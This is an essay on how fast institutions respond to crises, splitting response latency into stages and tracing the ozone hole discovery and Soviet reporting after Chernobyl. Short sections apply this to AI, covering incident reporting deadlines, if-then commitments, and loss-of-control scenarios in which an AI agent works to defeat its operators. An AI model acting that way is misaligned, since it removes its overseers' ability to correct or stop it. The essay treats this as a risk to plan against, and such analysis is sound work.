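# How fast institutions have responded to sudden crises, and what that implies for AI failures

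## Response latency: what it is and how it is measured

Response latency is the time from the start of a harm until the first measure that could limit it takes effect. A disease may spread for weeks before a health ministry closes schools, and an industrial gas may build up in the air for decades before governments ban it. In both cases people suffer harm that an earlier measure would have prevented, and the amount depends on how long the delay lasts and how fast the harm grows.

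Response latency matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because much AI policy consists of plans to react. Some governments require companies to report serious incidents, and several developers have promised to take specific safety measures once their systems reach specified levels of capability. These arrangements help only if people can notice a failure, report it, decide what to do and act in time to limit the harm. Past crises offer some evidence on whether institutions respond that quickly.

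Four of those crises have left good records. The ozone hole is a seasonal thinning over Antarctica of the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Its main cause was chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, and wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. The financial crisis of 2007 to 2008 grew out of losses on American mortgages. Lenders could not tell which banks held the bad loans, so they cut lending to nearly all of them, and several very large institutions failed or needed a public rescue. COVID-19, a respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan to almost every country. People could pass on the virus before they felt ill.

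### The five lags

A single figure for latency hides where the time went. One ministry may learn of an outbreak late and act at once, while another learns early and argues for weeks. Their latencies can be equal, yet the first ministry needs better surveillance and the second needs a quicker way to decide. It therefore helps to cut the delay into stages:

- Detection lag runs from the start of the harm until someone notices a sign of it.
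- Reporting lag runs from that first notice until the information reaches a body able to act.
- Decision lag runs from the arrival of the information until that body orders a measure.
- Implementation lag runs from the order until the measure is in force.
- Effect lag runs from the measure in force until the harm falls.

Response latency is the sum of the detection, reporting, decision and implementation lags. It excludes the effect lag, but people continue to suffer during that lag, so an estimate of the harm from a slow response has to include it too.

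The idea of dividing a delay in this way comes from economics. In *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, Milton Friedman (1948) doubted that governments could smooth out booms and slumps by adjusting taxes, spending and the money supply as they went along, in large part because of lags. He split the delay in any such action into the time from the need for action to the recognition of that need, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects.

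His recognition lag covers both detection and reporting. He had little reason to separate the two, since a treasury or central bank reads the economic statistics itself. In a reactor accident or an outbreak, the first person to notice is more often an operator or a nurse, who has no power to evacuate a town and has to get the news to someone who does. His lag between recognition and action covers both decision and implementation, since he included both choosing a new tax rate and printing the new forms. His lag between action and effects is the effect lag.

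Friedman also suspected that measures which are quick to take are slow to work. A central bank can buy bonds promptly, but he expected the effect on spending to take the longest of all to appear. Public works take a long time to start, but then they employ people almost immediately. He offered this ordering only as a first approximation and admitted that nobody had trustworthy evidence on how long the effect lag is. Still, if he was even roughly right, a government that chooses the measure it can order soonest may choose one that is the last to help.

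His remedy was rules that take effect without a decision. In a slump, tax receipts fall and unemployment payments rise without anyone having to declare a slump, so the recognition lag disappears, and good administration can cut the delay before action to almost nothing. The effect lag remains, and he thought legal or administrative reform could do little to shorten it. Friedman (1961) later added, in *The Lag in Effect of Monetary Policy*, that inertia and politics lengthen the time between recognition and action, because officials are slow to reverse a policy that has turned out to be wrong.

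### Where the clock starts and stops

Suppose that a new fever breaks out in a small country, and that the dates are as follows.

| Date | Event | Lag that ends here | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The first patient falls ill | | |
| 9 March | A nurse records an unusual cluster of fevers | Detection | 8 |
| 11 March | Her report reaches the health ministry | Reporting | 2 |
| 16 March | The ministry orders the markets to close | Decision | 5 |
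| 20 March | The markets close | Implementation | 4 |
| 31 March | New cases begin to fall | Effect | 11 |

The response latency is 19 days, counted from the first patient's illness to the closure of the markets. Other figures are also correct, but they measure the time between different events. The health minister can truthfully claim to have responded within a day, because a team of investigators set out on 12 March. Counting from the nurse's entry to the ministry's order gives seven days. Counting from the first patient's infection, five days before he fell ill, to the closure of the markets gives 24 days. The outbreak went on growing for 30 days after the first illness.

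In real outbreaks, too, the measured response time depends on which endpoint is used. Public health agencies now use a target called 7-1-7: detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one day of detection, and complete seven early response actions, such as laboratory confirmation and infection control in hospitals, within seven days of notification. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, applied it to 41 public health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. The median time from notification to the first response action was zero days, while the median time to complete all the applicable actions was eight days, one day longer than the target. Only 11 of the 41 events met all three parts of the target.

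Other researchers use an earlier endpoint. *Implementation of early warning, alert and response*, a study of the 2023 Marburg virus outbreak in Tanzania, measures response time only until action begins. Its response figure therefore cannot be compared with the eight days above, although both studies use the 7-1-7 label.

The starting point also needs a convention. Bochner and colleagues used the day the first known patient had symptoms for a disease new to an area, and the day cases rose above the usual level by a predetermined amount for a disease that is always present. The second rule is reasonable, but a higher threshold makes the outbreak's recorded start later and the health service's response look faster.

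Often nobody recorded the dates needed to measure latency. When officials in South Sudan applied the 7-1-7 target to nine past outbreaks, only two had all the dates, according to *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*. Thailand keeps much better records, but even there *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* could assess only 827 of 1,435 events against all three targets. Half of those met all three. Better-organised people probably handled the outbreaks with full records, so the published figures may well make the average response look faster than it was.

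Measurements of detection lag have a deeper bias, because they can only cover harms that someone has found. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) notes that when a type of AI harm has no recorded incidents, the reason may be weak detection and reporting rather than the absence of harm. Incident forms can at least record separate dates, as the European Commission's do for an incident's start, end and detection (*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026).

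Response latency ends when the first measure that could limit the harm takes effect, such as an evacuation or a ban. Committee meetings and fact-finding missions don't count. This end point is a compromise, and applying it requires judgement because people can disagree over whether a weak early measure could have limited the harm.

### How harm grows during a delay

In the simplest case, harm grows in proportion to the delay. If a pipe leaks ten litres an hour, fixing it in half the time halves the spill. Intuitions about delay tend to come from cases like this.

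Epidemics in their early phase behave differently, because each infected person infects others. Here the useful quantity is the doubling time, the time in which a growing harm becomes twice as large. If *L* is the delay and *d* the doubling time, then

harm after the delay = starting harm × 2^(*L*/*d*)

If infections double every 3 days, they double four times during a 12-day delay, growing from 100 to 1,600. Cutting the delay to 9 days halves the final number, regardless of whether the three days are saved through faster laboratory work or a faster cabinet decision.

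Since only the ratio of *L* to *d* matters, an error in the doubling time harms a plan as much as an error in the delay. Early published estimates mostly put COVID-19's doubling time at five to seven days. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases in European countries doubled about every three days before restrictions, with a range from 2.2 to 4.3. Over 12 days, cases would grow by a factor of four if they doubled every six days, but the true factor, at three days, was nearer 16.

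Pellis and colleagues also estimated that governments had to wait at least nine days, the typical time between infection and hospital admission, to see whether a restriction was working. Confirmed cases could grow eightfold in that time. Much of that growth came from infections that predated the restriction, so it did not prove that the restriction had failed. But a government could not yet tell whether it had, and if the measure turned out to be too weak, the government would have to wait again to see whether a stronger one worked.

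The length of the effect lag depends on which harm is counted. In the simulations in *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures*, mild infections peaked about two days after a perfect intervention, severe ones after nine days and critical ones after 15. When the intervention was 70 per cent effective, the peaks came after roughly seven, 17 and 30 days. Hospitals can therefore keep filling up for a month after a fairly effective measure begins.

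An epidemic cannot keep doubling because it eventually runs short of people to infect, so the formula fits only the period before that. This is also when an early response can achieve the most.

A third pattern is harm from a stock, an accumulated amount that persists for decades. Suppose factories release one tonne a year of a gas, half of which breaks down in 50 years. If a ban comes ten years late, the air holds a little over nine extra tonnes when the ban takes effect, and more than four and a half of them remain 50 years later. This happens even though yearly emissions stay constant. Because the gas persists, the effect lag can be longer than all the other lags combined. Chlorofluorocarbons are a stock of this kind, and so is the longer-lived part of the fallout from Chernobyl.

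The financial crisis fits none of these patterns well. Confidence in a bank can hold for months and then disappear in a day, so it is hard to say what the doubling time would be.

### Adaptive planning and the sudden failure

In adaptive planning, planners watch chosen indicators and change course when those indicators move, instead of following one forecast. Dutch flood protection is a leading example. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise over the next century, and building today for the worst case would be wasteful. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how planners can choose indicators, called signposts, and agree in advance on triggers, which are the values or events at which officials take a set measure.

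The method depends on lead time, the time it takes to study, prepare and carry out a measure. Planners work backwards from the point at which the present defences will no longer be adequate. If a barrier is adequate up to 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, its replacement takes 20 years to design and build, and the sea rises one centimetre a year, planners must decide by the time the sea has risen 30 centimetres. If the sea starts rising faster, they must decide at a lower level.

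This approach is attractive because it does not require anyone to predict the future correctly. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with the more usual approach, in which a government ranks risks by likelihood and impact and prepares for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped the British risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. In AI, the nearest thing to a trigger is the "if-then commitment", a developer's promise to take a stated safety measure if its systems reach a stated dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues think these commitments partly remove the need for prediction, but note that thresholds differ between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a system has crossed one.

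Rearranging the growth formula gives how low a trigger must be. Suppose that a harm must stay below some limit, and that 12 days pass between the trigger and the effect of the measure. If the harm doubles every three days, the trigger has to be set at one sixteenth of the limit, and if it doubles every day, at 1/4,096. At that second level, a real alarm is hard to tell from ordinary noise, so planners have to choose between frequent false alarms and a late response.

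In the extreme case of a sudden failure, such as a reactor explosion, the radiation reading passes every threshold at about the same moment, so a trigger tied to the harm cannot start the response before the harm occurs. Planners can still watch for conditions that precede a failure, such as skipped safety checks, but they face a difficulty that Haasnoot and colleagues found in flood planning. Indicators of outside conditions tend to change early, but decision-makers may find indicators of actual damage more convincing. In a sudden failure, the damage indicators change too late to be useful.

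Irreversible harm, which can be undone only at extreme cost or not at all, raises a separate problem. Adaptive planning tolerates mistakes because planners can observe the results and correct them, but they cannot do this if the first mistake is permanent. Harm can be sudden but reversible, as in many power cuts, or slow but irreversible, as in the loss of a species over a century. Adaptive planning is hardest when a failure is both sudden and irreversible.

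Some researchers fear that AI could produce such a case. Their concern is mostly with AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) takes this definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and argues that a response plan makes sense when regaining control would be extremely costly, but only work done beforehand can help when it would be impossible.

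Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could unfold faster than people can decide. For accidental ones, he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions like trading halts on stock exchanges or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. This resembles Friedman's 1948 idea of replacing a decision with a rule. But against an AI system that works to defeat its operators, Gruetzemacher prefers measures that people authorise deliberately and step up over time, which brings back the decision lag. His framework is a proposal based more on analogy with other fields than on trials.

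The European Union's AI Act gives companies two to 15 days to report a serious incident, but *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that an effective emergency response may need the information within hours or minutes. Nobody knows how quickly the harm from an AI failure would double. If it doubled every six hours, it would grow 256-fold during a two-day reporting delay.

Implementation can be just as slow if nobody has prepared for it. In a pilot exercise, Mengesha and colleagues asked which government capabilities, such as containing a deployed model, a state could improvise in the time an AI crisis would allow. They rated 13 and judged that all but one needed advance preparation. The team did the rating itself, gave each capability at most two ratings, and left 52 others on its list unrated, so the count is little more than an informed guess. If it is even roughly right, a government could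 get a prompt warning, decide at once, and still have no measure it could implement in time.

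## Detection: how the ozone hole was found late

Scientists warned of damage to the ozone layer years before anyone observed it. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. As the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer*, CFCs are very stable in the lower atmosphere, but higher up they break apart and release chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone.

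Molina and Rowland were right about chlorine, but researchers expected the ozone loss to be small and to appear somewhere other than Antarctica. Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on NASA's satellite ozone data at the time, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) the consensus that the loss would appear first at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, where ozone naturally varies little. Because there is not much ozone at that height, total ozone (the amount in the whole column of air above a place) would fall by only about 1 per cent a decade worldwide.

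Observers could hardly have measured such a small loss. In *Interview of Joseph Farman* (Norton, 1999), Farman, who oversaw the British Antarctic Survey's ozone measurements, said that nobody could keep an ozone instrument accurate to better than 2 or 3 per cent over the long term. He thought it would take 30 or 40 years to be sure of a 3 per cent decline.

He also took the theory to mean that the tropics would lose ozone first and the polar regions last. When he and a colleague looked for trends in their Antarctic data in the 1970s, they examined January to March, when ozone there is steadiest. That is a sensible way to look for a small, gradual change, but the large loss came in September and October.

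Ozone at 40 kilometres was what flood planners would call the signpost. Scientists had chosen it using models that left out the most important process over Antarctica. In *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985) pointed out that the models described a single latitude, 30° north, and that people often accepted the results by default as global estimates.

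Antarctic ozone had been falling each spring since about 1975, as Solomon, Garcia and colleagues found in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley, a British research station, was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. That made Halley's spring loss about thirty times faster than the predicted global loss.

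### Low readings at Halley

Staff at Halley measured ozone with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the strength of sunlight at pairs of wavelengths that ozone absorbs to different degrees. A fairly normal reading is 300 Dobson units (DU), equivalent to a layer of pure ozone three millimetres thick at ground-level pressure.

Jonathan Shanklin, who joined the Survey in 1977, told Norton (1999, *Jon Shanklin*) that it had lacked the staff to process these observations, and about ten years' worth had accumulated. Typists keyed in the figures, and Shanklin checked them for mistakes, such as a 1 misread as a 7 or a time taken from the station's kitchen clock. The full records came back by ship, usually more than a year late, though the stations sent some current readings to Cambridge by radio. So Shanklin could learn of a low value quickly, but he could not yet tell whether it was part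 of a long decline.

On 10 October 1983 he wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre that Halley was recording about 200 DU. He asked whether satellite data confirmed this, and whether the eruption of the El Chichón volcano in April 1982 might be the cause. On 29 November an official replied that he had passed the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone. But Wallops measured ozone from the ground, balloons and rockets, while the satellite team worked at NASA's Goddard centre in Maryland. Bhartia and McPeters know of no record that anyone at Wallops contacted Goddard. Shanklin later said, in a comment under Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), that he had also written to the centre that arranged comparisons between satellite and ground readings, which never replied.

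These failed inquiries probably delayed the discovery less than one might think. Goddard had not yet processed its data for that October, so it could not have confirmed anything. Bhartia and McPeters add that satellites had occasionally recorded about 200 DU over Antarctica since 1970, so one such value was not very surprising. The downward trend was alarming, but nobody had established it yet.

In Cambridge, Farman first suspected the instruments. The Survey had installed a new one at Halley in January 1982. Some accounts say this was to check the low readings, but Shanklin told Norton that it was part of a planned rotation. He ran the new instrument beside the old one for two weeks and their readings matched, which made an instrument fault less likely but did not convince Farman.

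Farman also had a sound objection to Shanklin's first graphs. They showed the average ozone for each October, which depended heavily on when the polar vortex broke up. The vortex is a ring of strong winds that circles Antarctica in winter and isolates the air inside. When it breaks up in spring, ozone-rich air flows in, and this could happen in mid-October one year and weeks later the next. Farman wanted the calibration checked, but everyone had other work, and by his account the question went unresolved for about a year.

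He took it up again because an advisory committee was about to visit. On Sunday 11 November 1984, he and his colleague Brian Gardiner went through the observations made in direct sunlight, the most reliable kind, along with the routine instrument tests. A comparison of ozone before and after the polar night persuaded him. In the early years of the record, ozone had been about the same when the sun returned as when it had set. Now it was much lower when the sun returned, and he could find no similar drop at other times of year. The three men submitted their paper to *Nature* on Christmas Eve, and the journal published it on 16 May 1985. Farman recalled that one referee called the result impossible but said it should be published if true.

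### The satellite record

NASA had a better view from its Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, which carried two instruments that measured ozone over most of the globe. But contaminants on their optical surfaces degraded both instruments within a year, and an international panel judged them unfit to track the small changes that the models predicted. The NASA team found a correction for total ozone in about 1983. Even then, it processed the data nearly nine months late, which Bhartia and McPeters attribute to slow computers and a lack of digital links. In his interview with Farman, Norton mentions another explanation. Albert Fleig, who led the team, had told him that they could have processed a measurement within six hours, but that it took six months because they had other things to do.

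The software processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984. The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and the software calculated how much ozone would produce each reading. It used 21 standard profiles, each a typical distribution of ozone by height, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them.

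The number of flags jumped over Antarctica. The team first suspected the satellite, which was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. They then looked for a ground measurement. The world ozone archive had no readings from Halley, and its readings from the South Pole were about 300 DU where the satellite gave less than 180.

The South Pole figures were wrong. The scientists responsible for them concluded in 1986 that operators had measured at the wrong wavelengths, although Farman doubted that this mistake could produce such plausible numbers. Halley's readings would have supported the satellite data, but the Survey had not sent them to the archive. Farman told Norton that he had seen little point in submitting raw data that his team would later revise, and admitted to some laziness.

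In October 1984 the NASA team received new readings from the South Pole, which agreed with the satellite. Bhartia told Hansen (*Discovering the ozone hole*, 2012) that by December the team was highly confident that the loss was real. That month they submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague, where in August 1985 Bhartia presented a map of ozone over Antarctica on 1 October 1983. It showed that the loss covered an area the size of a continent, which the British could not have established from their few stations. Another slide compared ozone levels on 3 October 1979 and 3 October 1983. They had dropped sharply over Antarctica, with no visible change at lower latitudes.

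### Did NASA's software throw the data away?

NASA's software flagged doubtful ozone values but never simply threw them out, according to a reply by McPeters reproduced in IMS Bulletin's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). He was answering a statistician who had written to NASA to ask whether a popular story was true. In that story, NASA would have discovered the hole first if its software had not automatically discarded the low values, and its scientists found them only after the British paper prompted them to look again. McPeters traced the story to a colleague who had given a wrong answer in a television interview and who had not been working on the ozone data at the time.

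Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often repeated the popular version, came to the same conclusion. Most of his evidence is statements by Bhartia and McPeters, so his account is not fully independent. But he also obtained the abstract the team submitted to the Prague conference. They wrote it about five months before the British paper appeared, so they cannot have needed that paper to find the low values.

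The accounts differ slightly. Bhartia and McPeters date the processing to June 1984, Schmidt to August, and McPeters's 1990 letter to July. Schmidt and the letter say the software flagged values below 180 DU, while Bhartia and McPeters mention only values far outside the range of 200 to 650 DU. These figures are compatible if the lowest total in the standard profiles was 200 and the software flagged only values below 180. The dates are harder to reconcile, but a two-month difference hardly matters to the argument.

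Farman was still scornful in an interview for the British Library, which a reader quotes in a comment on Schmidt's article. He complained that NASA had been flagging about 70 per cent of its October data while "no-one was looking at it". He thought it mad to spend millions of dollars on an instrument and then refuse to pay one person to look at the data.

Bhartia and McPeters say the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. Both claims can be largely true, because the team could not react to flags until it had processed the data, about eight months after the measurements. Farman had no inside knowledge of how NASA handled the flags, but his complaint about staffing fits what Fleig told Norton.

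There may also have been an earlier warning. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies (2015) remembers plotting, in the winter of 1978, where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. Some of the failures were implausibly low ozone values, and these clustered over Antarctica. Senior scientists at NASA puzzled over the plot for most of an hour and then moved on. Kleespies regards it as an early sign of ozone destruction, but the data predate the decline at Halley by several years, so the low values may have been natural or simply errors. Probably no one could have discovered the hole from that plot, but the team had no explanation for the pattern and did not pursue one.

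### Noticing and believing

By the end of 1984, two groups had independently concluded that the ozone loss was real, though they had spent the time since October 1983 very differently.

| Step | British Antarctic Survey | NASA satellite team |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments record the low values | October 1983 | October 1983 |
| Someone notices them | October 1983 | June to August 1984 |
| The group believes them | November 1984 | October to December 1984 |
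| The group presents them in public | May 1985 | August 1985 |

The British noticed the low ozone readings almost at once but took 13 months to believe them. NASA took eight to ten months to notice the low values in its own data, and then two to six months to believe them. Faster processing, which the British had, would have helped NASA most. The British needed an independent measurement to compare with their own, which NASA had. Schmidt therefore blames poor communication between isolated groups more than overconfidence in software, and the record mostly supports him. But the South Pole error would have delayed even a well-connected team, at least until someone sent it the readings from Halley.

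Only the delay in noticing counts as detection lag. The months of checking count as reporting lag, because the information had not yet reached anyone who could restrict CFCs. Measured from 1975, the detection lag was about eight years, and about 19 months then passed between the first notice and the *Nature* paper.

Some of that eight-year delay was unavoidable. Bhartia told Hansen that the satellite data contained hints in 1981 but showed the hole clearly only from about 1983. Farman thought he would have been badly confused if he had started looking a year or two earlier, because the effect was smaller then. Checking was also useful, because most apparent trends in ozone records had turned out to be instrument faults. Shigeru Chubachi reported unusually low values from the Japanese station Syowa at a conference in 1984, but because of the same caution, his report attracted little notice.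 Farman thought the Syowa record was too patchy to show that anything systematic was happening.

### The dispute over the cause

Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin blamed the ozone loss on chlorine from CFCs. Farman told Norton that the chemical company ICI saw the paper before publication and objected that blaming CFCs was not good science. He conceded the point but kept the claim, because he could think of no other relevant change in the Antarctic atmosphere.

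Other scientists proposed two explanations that did not involve CFCs. The first was that air low in ozone was rising from below and displacing the ozone-rich air. The second was that a peak in solar activity had created extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone. Farman disputed the first, saying that the Survey's records of wind and temperature had barely changed while ozone collapsed. Shanklin thought the long Halley record should have ruled out the second immediately, since it covered more than one solar cycle and ozone had not fallen in the earlier ones.

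These were good arguments against the alternatives, but they did not explain how chlorine could destroy so much ozone. Farman acknowledged that the reactions then known might have accounted for a loss of 10 or 15 per cent, but the actual loss was about 30. In 1986 Solomon and colleagues proposed that the missing step was reactions on the surface of cloud particles. Thin clouds form in the stratosphere in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, and reactions that are slow or absent in a gas can run quickly on their particles. This also explained why the worst losses occurred over Antarctica.

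NASA sent a first expedition to Antarctica that year and ran a large aircraft campaign, the Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment, in 1987. According to Schmidt, the campaign provided the definitive evidence for chlorine and for the reactions on the clouds. By then ozone had been declining for about twelve years, and two years had passed since the *Nature* paper. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs, in September 1987.

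## Reporting: what Soviet authorities knew and told after Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, unlike over Antarctica, people noticed the harm at once, and the delay came in reporting it. Reactor 4 exploded at 01:23 on Saturday 26 April 1986, during an electrical test before planned maintenance, and firefighters were soon fighting fires on the roofs. Officials in Moscow would not order an evacuation until they learned that the explosion had destroyed the reactor. The roughly 47,000 residents of Pripyat, a town a few kilometres from the plant, needed to know to stay indoors. Parents much further away needed to know that fresh milk was dangerous, and foreign governments needed to know that a radioactive cloud was coming. The news reached these groups at very different times.

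The table uses Soviet time, which was two hours ahead of Swedish time in 1986, according to the anti-nuclear group WISE.

| Soviet time | Event | Time since the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 05:00 | Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, hears of an explosion but also that the reactor is intact | 3½ hours |
| 26 April, after 10:00 | The plant's director signs a written report | At least 8½ hours |
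| 26 April, 20:00 | The head of a government commission reaches Pripyat | 18½ hours |
| 26 April, near midnight | He decides to evacuate the town | 22½ hours |
| 27 April, 14:00 | The evacuation begins | 36½ hours |
| 28 April, just before 09:00 | A radiation alarm sounds at Forsmark in Sweden | 55½ hours |
| 28 April, 15:00 | Swedish analysts conclude that a Soviet reactor is the likely source | 61½ hours |
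| 28 April, 21:00 | Soviet television announces the accident | 67½ hours |
| 14 May | Gorbachev addresses the country | 18 days |

### The plant's own account

The false report that the reactor was intact came from the plant. According to the diary of a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, the party secretary in charge of energy got his information from the plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov. The National Security Archive, an American research group, included the diary in its collection *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019).

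The plant director's written report, *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* (Bryukhanov, 1986), described a collapsed roof and walls but no damage to the reactor itself. It gave the radiation close to the accident as "up to 1000" microroentgens a second, or 3.6 roentgens an hour. (The roentgen is an old unit of radiation exposure.) *Political Fallout* (Geist, 2014) points out that this was the most the plant's working meters could show. The true level was therefore at least that high, so by writing "up to" the director turned a minimum into a maximum. Two days later the Politburo heard that the level near the reactor was 1,000 roentgens, presumably per hour, about 280 times as much.

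The energy ministry passed the director's account to the party's Central Committee. In *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS*, first deputy minister Makukhin (1986) wrote that plant staff were taking steps to cool the core, which the explosion had already blown apart. He added that health ministry officials saw no need to evacuate the town.

Moscow also received reports from the KGB, the Soviet security service. Its Kiev chief, Bykhov, reported radiation levels of 20 to 25 microroentgens a second on the plant's territory and 4 to 14 in Pripyat in *About the Explosion at Chernobyl NPP* (1986). The Pripyat figures matched the director's. Geist attributes the low readings in the KGB's reports to the plant's meters, so the KGB mostly repeated the plant's errors, and the similarity would have reassured anyone in Moscow who compared the two sets of reports.

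It is hard to say how far Bryukhanov lied and how far he could not believe what had happened. Poor instruments could have misled an honest manager. But the journalist Vladimir Gubarev told the Central Committee, in a secret letter summarised by the National Security Archive, that the radiation situation in Pripyat was clear within an hour. Even Bryukhanov's own figures for the town were hundreds of times the natural background. The historian Plokhy (2018), in *The Chernobyl Cover-Up*, thinks that nobody in the local hierarchy dared to take responsibility for declaring the reactor dead. According to WISE, the judges at Bryukhanov's 1987 trial found that he had also signed false paperwork before the accident, certifying in December 1983 that all tests at the plant had succeeded although an earlier version of the fatal test had failed.

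His report was at least prompt. It would have met the 24-hour deadline that *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes for AI companies, based partly on American nuclear rules.

### The commission and the evacuation

Gorbachev approved a commission on the Saturday morning but did not call an emergency Politburo meeting. The commission's head, deputy premier Boris Shcherbina, was in Siberia on business and did not reach Pripyat until about 20:00. The premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, told a later meeting that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm" until Shcherbina got there, according to the minutes in the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). Local officials could presumably have corrected that information earlier, but Gubarev described them as paralysed and unable to act without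 orders from Moscow.

According to Plokhy, the commission accepted that evening that the core was damaged. Soon after 21:00 there were new explosions in the reactor, the wind picked up, and radiation in the town's main square rose from 40 to about 330 microroentgens a second. Armen Abagian, one of the commission's scientists, demanded an evacuation after seeing children running in the streets and laundry hanging out to dry.

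The commission's senior medical officer hesitated because regulations from 1963 did not require officials to evacuate civilians until individuals had accumulated 75 roentgens. The commission expected people in Pripyat to receive about 4.5 a day, so they would have reached the threshold after nearly 17 days. Like the damage indicators in flood planning, this trigger depended on harm that people had already suffered.

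Shcherbina gave way near midnight but still needed approval from above. Two party secretaries refused before Ryzhkov agreed to an evacuation the next day. Geist disputes this timing and says it is a common error to claim that Shcherbina made the final decision that evening, so the midnight entry in the table is less certain than the others.

The Ukrainian government began preparing for an evacuation before Shcherbina ordered one. At 20:00, as he was arriving, it secretly ordered preparations with 1,125 buses, according to the journalist Higginbotham in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*. The buses then waited for hours on contaminated roads. Officials had planned to start the evacuation in the morning but missed that deadline, and the town's radio announced it soon after 13:00. Loading began at 14:00 and was nearly complete by 16:30. Serdyuk (1986), in *Some First-Priority Questions*,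 reported health ministry figures showing that 27,500 people went to the official destinations and about 20,000 left separately.

Until that broadcast, residents had no reliable information. Plokhy writes that the authorities had cut the intercity telephone lines and forbidden plant workers to tell their families what had happened. Rumours spread anyway, and some people packed their bags on the first night. But many spent the Saturday outdoors, and there were weddings. In the early hours of 26 April, radiation had passed the level at which Soviet law required an automatic public warning, but one official after another ignored this. Some schoolchildren received iodine tablets and advice to stay indoors, so at least a few local officials understood the danger.

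### The alarm at Forsmark

Just before 07:00 Swedish time on Monday 28 April, an employee at the Forsmark nuclear plant set off an alarm by walking past a radiation monitor, according to the Kyiv Post. The plant's managers found nothing wrong inside the reactor buildings, but they evacuated everyone not needed to run the reactors and alerted the local radio station before anyone knew where the radiation came from.

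The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes what happened next. The institute heard of the alarm at about 10:00 and convened its emergency group half an hour later. At 12:15 someone alerted the defence research institute, which had air filters around the country to detect nuclear weapons tests. Its staff analysed the latest filter from Stockholm, and the proportions of radioactive elements showed that there had been a reactor accident. Wind records showed that the air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 13:00 the analysts had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. According to Jensen and Lindhe's *Monitoring the fallout*, suspicion fell first on Ignalina in Lithuania, which was much closer.

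The Swedes took six hours from the first alarm to reach a roughly correct answer, with no help from the Soviet Union. They could have started sooner, because some of Sweden's automatic radiation stations had recorded rising levels on Sunday 27 April, but nobody began to collect their data systematically until Monday morning.

Soviet leaders evidently expected foreigners to find out about the accident, and that may have hurried them into announcing it as much as any actual inquiry did. In the National Security Archive's minutes of the Politburo meeting on 28 April, Gorbachev called for a statement without delay and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, remarked that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic. Nobody mentioned Sweden, which weakens the case that Sweden forced the government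 to admit the accident.

Even so, when Swedish officials asked that day whether a Soviet plant had leaked, Soviet officials said no, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported. Hours later, at 21:00 according to the Ukrainian Institute of National Remembrance, the evening television news carried a statement of a few sentences, which the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL has preserved. It said that an accident had damaged a reactor, the injured were receiving help, and the government had set up a commission. It gave no advice about radiation. The state news agency TASS added that this was the first such accident in the Soviet Union, UPI (1986) reported, but a Soviet plutonium plant had had a serious accident in 1957.

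A spokesman for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, said it did not hear from Moscow until 29 April. The head of the Soviet atomic energy committee said he had notified the agency as soon as he learned of the accident. Both accounts may be true, in which case the official responsible for telling the world was among the last to know. According to the IAEA's director general, the Soviet government offered the agency detailed information on 9 May, and experts reviewed the accident in Vienna in late August. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents that September.

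### Secrecy after the announcement

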